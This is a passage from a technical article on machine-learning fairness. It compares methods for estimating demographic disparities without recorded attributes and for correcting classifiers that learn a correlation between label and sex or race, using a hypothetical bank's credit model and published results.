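2. For each person, multiply the original probability of each sex by that sex's new estimated share divided by its share in the auxiliary data. Rescale the two results so that they add up to 1.
3. Repeat both steps until the estimate stops changing.

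In the example, the estimate is 73% after the first round, 70% after the second, and eventually reaches the correct 50%. The method relies on the clues working the same way in both datasets. If a clue used to be right 70% of the time and is now right 60%, the correction will be wrong.

Fabris and colleagues measured the average error of the estimated disparity. The first two columns of results below come from the sampling protocol, in which they varied the correlation between label and attribute in the classifier's training data. For the last two, they changed the groups' shares among the people the classifier was tested on.

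| Dataset | Correlated training data: classify-and-count | Correlated training data: SLD | Changed test population: classify-and-count | Changed test population: SLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.112 | 0.013 | 0.382 | 0.055 |
| COMPAS | 0.328 | 0.114 | 0.541 | 0.169 |
| Credit card | 0.152 | 0.047 | 0.345 | 0.190 |

SLD was much more accurate in every case, but the first experiment was easy because the auxiliary and test data had the same distribution. In that experiment, averaging the uncorrected probabilities did even better than SLD, with errors of 0.008 to 0.026, and so did assuming that the group shares had not changed. SLD's advantage appeared when the population changed and the errors from uncorrected averaging rose to about 0.3 on all three datasets.

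The estimate's accuracy also depends on how clearly the features reveal the group. On COMPAS, which has only six features, SLD's estimate differed from the true disparity by more than 0.1 about half the time in the first experiment. With errors that large, an auditor could easily mistake a fair classifier for an unfair one.

Collecting the auxiliary data can also be difficult. A company can ask customers to volunteer the information, but those who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and African-American patients were significantly less comfortable than White patients. When Fabris and colleagues skewed the auxiliary data to imitate such problems, SLD's average error was 0.081 on Adult and 0.160 on COMPAS, still well below classify-and-count's.

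Quantification reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it. One method that Fabris and colleagues tested gave much better group estimates than classify-and-count but was no better at identifying individuals. The estimators still contain a model that predicts sex or race, though, and someone could misuse that model. A method for estimating racial disparities in US health care was later used to pick out individual borrowers who might be owed compensation for discrimination by car lenders. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) extends quantification to search results, such as ranked lists of job candidates, and also needs labelled demographic data.

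These experiments estimated demographic disparity, which can't by itself show that a classifier has confused the label with the group. The bank could, in principle, use the same approach for the four-cell test. Suppose the classifier accepts 72% of creditworthy applicants, and men are 50% of creditworthy applicants but 68% of the accepted ones. The acceptance rate is then 0.68 × 0.72 / 0.50, or 98%, for creditworthy men and 46% for creditworthy women. Repeating the calculation for uncreditworthy applicants would fill in the other two cells.

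To do this, the bank has to know who is creditworthy. It eventually finds out which of its borrowers repay their loans, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Fabris and colleagues leave this problem open. It is particularly serious here because the bank most needs to count the creditworthy women whom a biased classifier rejects.

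## Which remedies work, and what does each need?

A bank that finds its classifier has learned the correlation can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished network. Its options depend mainly on whether its files record each applicant's sex and whether they include any conflicting examples. If the files have no conflicting examples, the bank needs the extra information described earlier for complete correlation. The remedies below all require at least a few such examples.

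| Remedy | Where the attribute must be recorded | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling | All training examples | Enough conflicting examples to represent their cells |
| Worst-group training | All training and validation examples | Strong regularisation |
| Last-layer retraining | A smaller, balanced set | Preferably examples the network has not seen |
| Upweighting a first model's errors | Validation examples, for best results | A first model that relies heavily on the attribute |
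| Resampling to the deployment correlation | All training examples | A sample of labels and attributes from deployment |
| Fair representation learning | All training examples | Inputs that reveal the attribute clearly |

### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting makes mistakes on rare combinations of label and attribute count for more. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, give the weights for data with C equally common labels, C attribute values and an agreement rate of p:

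aligned examples: 1 / (C · p)

conflicting examples: (C − 1) / (C · (1 − p))

With two labels and an agreement rate of 0.9, the weights are 0.556 and 5.

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy men | 225 | 0.556 | 125 |
| Uncreditworthy men | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| Creditworthy women | 25 | 5 | 125 |
| Uncreditworthy women | 225 | 0.556 | 125 |

In the weighted file, sex does not predict creditworthiness, so the log-odds shift of 2.20 disappears and the best rule for both sexes is a single cut-off at 0. In a population where sex and creditworthiness are unrelated, using this cut-off raises accuracy from 72% to 84% and the acceptance rate of creditworthy women from 46% to 84%.

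Resampling has a similar effect. The bank can copy each conflicting record until it appears nine times, or keep only 25 records from each cell and discard the other 400.

When the label or the sensitive attribute is unevenly distributed, a developer must choose between making all four combinations of the two equally common and removing only the correlation while keeping their overall distributions. The second scheme gives each example the weight Pr(Y = y) · Pr(S = s) / Pr(Y = y, S = s). High-earning women make up about 3.6% of the Adult data, so their weight is 6.9 under the first scheme and 2.2 under the second. The first scheme also raises the share of high earners from 25% to 50%, and a classifier trained on it will predict high incomes too often unless the developer corrects for that.

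Large weights make the result less stable because it depends more on a few records. A standard measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which for these weights equals 4p(1 − p) times the number of records, where p is the agreement rate. The bank's 500 weighted records are equivalent to about 180 equally weighted ones. At an agreement rate of 0.99, they would be equivalent to only about 20.

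It can therefore be better to reweight only part of the way. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, study a related mismatch, in which a group's share of the training data differs from its share of the deployment population. Let λ be the total weight on the smaller group, π its share in deployment, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of training examples from the smaller and larger group. They prove that the expected excess error is at most

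A · (λ − π)² + B · (λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀)

where A and B are constants that depend on the problem. The first term is smallest when λ equals the deployment share, and the second when λ equals the training share. The best λ lies between them and moves towards the deployment share as the data grow.

In Asiaee and Aryan's most extreme test on the Adult dataset, women were 1% of the 500 training examples but half of the test population. Full reweighting made each of the five women count 99 times as much as a man. Accuracy was 81.3% with full reweighting, 82.3% with partial reweighting and 82.1% with no weights. These differences are small, but the results of full reweighting also varied about four times as much between runs as those of partial reweighting. The same reasoning should apply to a file with five conflicting examples, although they did not test that case.

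Weights can also lose their effect in a large network that fits every training example. The widest-margin classifier described earlier must give every example a score of at least 1, whatever its weight, so reweighting doesn't change it, although discarding aligned records does.

### Worst-group training and last-layer retraining

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error in the worst cell instead of the average error. At each step, the algorithm calculates the average loss in each of the four cells, raises the weights of those with high losses, and updates the network on the weighted sum. Unlike fixed weights, these weights depend on difficulty as well as size, so a large cell can also get a high weight if the network does badly on it.

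The main danger is that the network memorises the 25 creditworthy women, which brings their loss close to zero and leaves the algorithm nothing to correct. Developers therefore combine Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights or stop training early. Many also add C/√n to the loss of a cell with n examples, where C is a constant they choose. In the bank's file, this adds C/15 to each aligned cell and C/5 to each conflicting one.

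Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts with a network trained in the ordinary way. It assumes that the network has learned the intended features but that its last layer puts too much weight on the attribute. The developer retrains only the last layer, using a set with equal numbers of records from each cell. This is quick, but the smallest cell limits the size of the set. The bank could use at most 100 records, preferably ones it had held back from the original training.

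Delzer and Bender compared both methods with newer ones on the small image datasets described earlier, which had only eight training images in each conflicting cell. Two of the newer methods did particularly well:

- Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC) uses recorded attributes to find the direction in the network's internal features along which the attribute varies. It then retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along that direction.
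- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true label has changed too. If it has not, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. For example, if changing a blond person's apparent gender makes the network predict dark hair, the altered image becomes a new conflicting example.

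The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Label and correlated attribute | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smile, watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Cancer, colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Blond hair, gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 55.8% | 52.1% |

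On the CelebA task with gender, DFR and Group DRO made no measurable difference. Average accuracy over the four test cells was 72.7% before correction, 73.1% with DFR and 73.0% with Group DRO. It was 74.5% with RR-ClArC and 79.1% with CFKD. The smallest cell had 165 images, so an accuracy near 38% in that cell has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Both established methods performed poorly, but the test conditions were unusually unfavorable. DFR had to reuse 32 training images, which the CelebA network already classified perfectly, so retraining barely changed the last layer. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although developers normally use it from the start of training. Each conflicting cell had only two validation images, so its validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which made choosing between versions of a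 network close to guesswork.

Delzer and Bender note that both methods have worked well in studies with several hundred images in the smallest cells. DFR also helped on their own medical dataset of ovarian follicles, which had 93 training images in its smallest cell, raising worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

CFKD performed best and requires no attribute labels, but its teacher was a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data as a substitute for a human expert. A bank with enough balanced data to train such a teacher could train its classifier on that data directly. CFKD also required the most resources of any method, and it failed on a second version of the cancer dataset for reasons the researchers could not identify.

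De Moura Matos and colleagues try to avoid retraining. Their method keeps the trained network's weights and learns which units to switch off, using the balancing weights described above and a penalty on information about the attribute. They report that the remaining subnetworks are competitive with leading methods and improve further with fine-tuning. The method still needs the attribute's value for every training example.

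### When the attribute is not recorded

A classifier's mistakes can reveal which examples are conflicting. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model with extra weight on them. If the bank's first model follows the group rule exactly, its 50 mistakes are the 50 conflicting applicants, so the bank finds them without knowing anyone's sex.

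JTT works less well when its first model is better. The classifier with separate cut-offs for men and women would misclassify about 27 of the 50 conflicting applicants and 8 of the 450 aligned ones. The 27 are also unrepresentative, because the creditworthy women among them scored below the average for creditworthy applicants. Giving them extra weight partly trains the second model to treat low scores as normal for creditworthy women. JTT therefore stops training the first model early, when networks tend to rely most on easy features.

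Nam and colleagues' method, Learning from Failure, trains two networks side by side. The first has a loss that emphasises examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the attribute. The second gives each example the weight

loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

A creditworthy woman with a loss of 3 in the first network and 1 in the second has a weight of 0.75. A creditworthy man with losses of 0.1 and 1 has a weight of 0.09.

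Both methods can mistake wrongly labelled examples for conflicting ones, because a model tends to get both kinds wrong. Methods like these also still need attribute labels during validation to perform at their best, as Zhao, Li and Zhang (2025) point out in *Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Group Robust Classification*.

Zhao and colleagues propose a method that needs no attribute labels. They first train a network on part of the data so that it relies on the shortcut, and use it to extract features from the whole training set. They then weight the examples within each class so that the features have nearly the same mean and covariance as in the data overall. If the features mainly reflected sex, the method would increase the weights of the bank's 25 creditworthy women until they made up half of the creditworthy class, which gives the same nine-to-one ratio as before. Zhao and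 colleagues report results comparable to those of methods that use recorded attributes. But the method cannot distinguish a spurious feature from a legitimate one that is also easy to learn, such as age in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

A developer can also try to reconstruct the missing attribute. Delzer and Bender used Spectral Relevance Analysis, which makes a heat map of the parts of each image that influenced the prediction and groups similar maps together. It identified bright and dark backgrounds almost perfectly. On the blond hair task, they could not get usable labels for gender, the kind of attribute a bank or hospital would most want to reconstruct, because the method often grouped the photographs by background colour instead.

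### Matching the correlation in deployment

The remedies so far are meant to remove the correlation. Roh and colleagues argue that developers who want equal acceptance rates should instead adjust the training data to match the correlation they expect in deployment. Their argument starts from the conflict between accuracy and equal acceptance rates.

As noted earlier, if a classifier accepts men and women in the bank's file at the same rate, its error rates for the two groups add up to at least 0.8. With equally large groups, its accuracy therefore can't exceed 60%, even if the bank knows exactly who is creditworthy. When both groups and both labels are equally common, the limit is 1 − ρ/2 for a positive correlation ρ. It is 90% at a correlation of 0.2 and 100% at 0. Roh and colleagues extend a theorem by Menon and Williamson to show that a higher correlation worsens the trade-off between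 accuracy and fairness whenever the shares of each group and label stay the same.

They also consider a developer who wants the groups to have similar acceptance rates and similar error rates. If neither kind of disparity may exceed ε, then

(gap in label rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate) ≤ 2ε

With a gap of 0.8 and rates of 84% and 16%, ε must be at least 0.27. A bank could lower this minimum only by making its classifier worse at recognising creditworthy applicants, or by finding a population with a smaller gap.

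A constraint fitted to the training correlation produces the wrong cut-offs when the correlation changes. In the earlier example, a bank that equalised acceptance rates in its old file ended up favouring women in deployment. Roh and colleagues therefore add a step before training:

1. Estimate the gap between the groups' label rates in deployment from a small sample of labels and attributes.
2. Find cell shares that produce this gap while changing the original shares and margins as little as possible.
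3. Resample the training data to those shares, then train with any fairness algorithm.

If the bank expected a gap of 0.4 and kept its margins even, each aligned cell would hold 35% of the records and each conflicting cell 15%. The weights would be 0.78 and 3 instead of 0.556 and 5.

Roh and colleagues tested this with three fairness algorithms on artificial data and on COMPAS. The gap was half as large in the test data as in the training data. They measured unfairness as the largest difference between any group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. With two groups of equal size, this is half the demographic disparity.

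| Data and fairness algorithm | Algorithm alone | After removing the correlation | After matching the test correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, penalty on unfairness | 0.038 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| Artificial, adversary | 0.032 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| Artificial, adjusted batches | 0.048 | 0.055 | 0.003 |
| COMPAS, penalty on unfairness | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS, adversary | 0.054 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
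| COMPAS, adjusted batches | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.027 |

Without any fairness method, unfairness was 0.173 on the artificial data and 0.129 on COMPAS. Matching the correlation gave the lowest unfairness in every comparison, but several improvements on COMPAS were smaller than the variation between runs. The benefit grew with the size of the shift. When the gap in the artificial test data was 10% of the gap in the training data, matching reduced unfairness from 0.108 to 0.003 for the algorithm that adjusts its batches.

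Removing the correlation completely did worse than leaving it alone, because the test population still had half of it. For the same reason, the bank's single cut-off accepts more men than women if 70% of men and 30% of women in deployment are creditworthy. The difference in acceptance rates is 0.4 × (0.84 − 0.16), or about 0.27. Someone who wants equally creditworthy people treated equally would not count this as a fault, since the true positive rates are equal.

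In these tests, the researchers gave their method the exact gap. In a more realistic test, they trained on Adult and tested on census data from the 2010s. They estimated the gap from a sample of 1,000 people as 0.140, close to the true 0.147, and the method still beat the fairness algorithms used alone. A bank would find such a sample harder to obtain, because it sees repayments only from the people it accepted.

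### Removing the attribute from the representation

Fair representation learning tries to remove information about the group from a network's internal features, usually with an adversary, as null-sampling does. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues prove that a fair representation can't be both effective and harmless when training and test data have the same distribution. They call a representation effective if it removes information about the group that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps everything in the inputs that helps to predict the label in the test data.

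The proof uses the earlier split of the inputs into X_Z, the features that the condition causes, and X_S, the features that the attribute causes:

1. Ideal ordinary training encodes only what helps to predict the label. It therefore uses X_S only if X_S adds information to X_Z, which means the training data are biased. An effective method needs biased training data.
2. A representation without information about the group can't use X_S. It loses nothing only if X_S adds no information to X_Z in the test data. A harmless method needs unbiased test data.
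3. If both datasets have the same distribution, that distribution would have to be biased and unbiased at once.

The bank's classifier illustrates the cost. On data like the training set, ignoring sex lowers its accuracy from 93% to 84%.

The first step describes an ideal network, but real networks often encode a patient's sex or race even when the task doesn't require it. In principle, removing this unneeded information could help a network trained on limited data. But when Jones and colleagues trained and tested networks on data from the same distribution, removing it lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations of medical dataset and sensitive attribute.

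They then introduced each kind of disparity into the training data and tested on unbiased data. They trained 660 networks in total. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group under presentation disparities, but only when the images clearly revealed the group. It helped little under prevalence and annotation disparities. Across all three, the change in accuracy rose with subgroup separability, with rank correlations of 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the other. At low separability, removal substantially worsened performance for both groups. As in their earlier study, though, the high-separability pairs were all chest X-rays.

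Jones and colleagues suggest that when group information is hard to extract, it is more entangled with information about the disease, and removing one damages the other. Another problem arises when the groups differ in prevalence, meaning how often the positive label occurs. In the bank's file, the average repayment score is +0.8 for men and −0.8 for women because more of the men are creditworthy, so a representation with no information about sex can't keep the score intact. Some methods avoid this by removing group information separately among positive and negative examples. A bank with skewed records has little reason to expect much from the basic method, which doesn't treat them separately.

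### Does equality make everyone worse off?

Critics object that group fairness methods often reach equality by levelling down, which means lowering one group's results without improving the other's. The table compares two ways to remove the bank's disparity of 0.52 in a population where half of each sex is creditworthy. The first keeps the biased classifier but rejects a random 69% of the men it accepts. The second retrains the classifier on balanced data.

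| | Biased classifier | Random rejection of men | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy men accepted | 98% | 31% | 84% |
| Uncreditworthy men accepted | 54% | 17% | 16% |
| Creditworthy women accepted | 46% | 46% | 84% |
| Uncreditworthy women accepted | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Demographic disparity | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 65% | 84% |

Demographic disparity can't distinguish random rejection, which helps no woman, from balanced training, which nearly doubles the acceptance rate of creditworthy women. The objection therefore holds against any method that a developer judges by disparity alone.

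Something close to levelling down does happen in practice. When Asiaee and Aryan added a penalty for unequal acceptance rates on Adult, the disparity fell from about 0.08 to zero and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. Half of their test population were women, so by the income shares given earlier, a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would also have had no disparity and would have been about 79% accurate. The penalty may therefore have removed most of what the classifier had learned. If it did, equal acceptance rates on this data require a smaller loss of accuracy than the 4.6 points that Asiaee and Aryan present as the true loss.

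Worst-group accuracy is a better guide, but it can also rise while accuracy in other groups falls. On Delzer and Bender's images of squares, Group DRO raised it from 1.8% to 50.3%. Average accuracy over the four groups was then 61.3%, so the two best groups can't have averaged more than about 72%, although the uncorrected network had classified the aligned groups almost perfectly. CFKD reached 88.3% in the worst group and 94.5% on average, so a large loss of accuracy in other groups wasn't inevitable.

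Defenders of equal treatment can reply that some of these losses are justified. Balanced training takes loans away from uncreditworthy men who got them only because of their sex. Creditworthy men lose too, but their 98% acceptance rate depended on the same advantage. If the labels are biased, a fall in measured accuracy may not be a real loss. If a bank can make only a fixed number of loans, rejecting one applicant lets it accept another.

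That last point doesn't apply to medical diagnosis, where missing cancers in one group doesn't help the other. There, the reasonable aim is the best achievable performance for each group, which may leave some inequality. Random rejection is unjustified in both settings, because balanced training achieves the same equality and treats creditworthy applicants of both sexes better.

### When should acceptance rates be equal?

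Which remedies work depends on the source of the group difference, as Jones and Glocker argue, and the bank's model shows how much. Suppose the bank trains on its file with an agreement rate of 0.9 and requires either equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates, measured on that file.

| Source of the correlation | Equal acceptance rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lost records | Accepts 29% of men and 71% of women in deployment | Single cut-off, 50% of each accepted |
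| Random false labels | Single cut-off, 50% of each accepted | Accepts 79% of men and 47% of women in deployment |
| Real difference | 59% accurate, compared with 93% unconstrained | 84% accurate, compared with 93% unconstrained |

Requiring equal acceptance rates exactly corrects the false labels. The bank kept every file, so the men and women on record have the same distribution of repayment scores, and equal rates require equal cut-offs. If the bank had lost records instead, the remaining men would really be more creditworthy than the remaining women, and equal rates would require a stricter cut-off for men, which is wrong for the full set of applicants. This agrees with Blum and Stangl's theorem about missing records.

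When the difference between the groups is real, requiring equal acceptance rates overrides information that is correct and will still be correct in deployment. The bank would reject 45% of creditworthy men and accept 45% of uncreditworthy women, some of whom would end up with debts they can't repay. A bank might still choose equal rates on ethical grounds, but it would be deciding who should bear these harms, not correcting an error in its data.

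Lost records and a real difference can produce identical files, so the bank needs evidence from outside its file to choose between the first and third rows.
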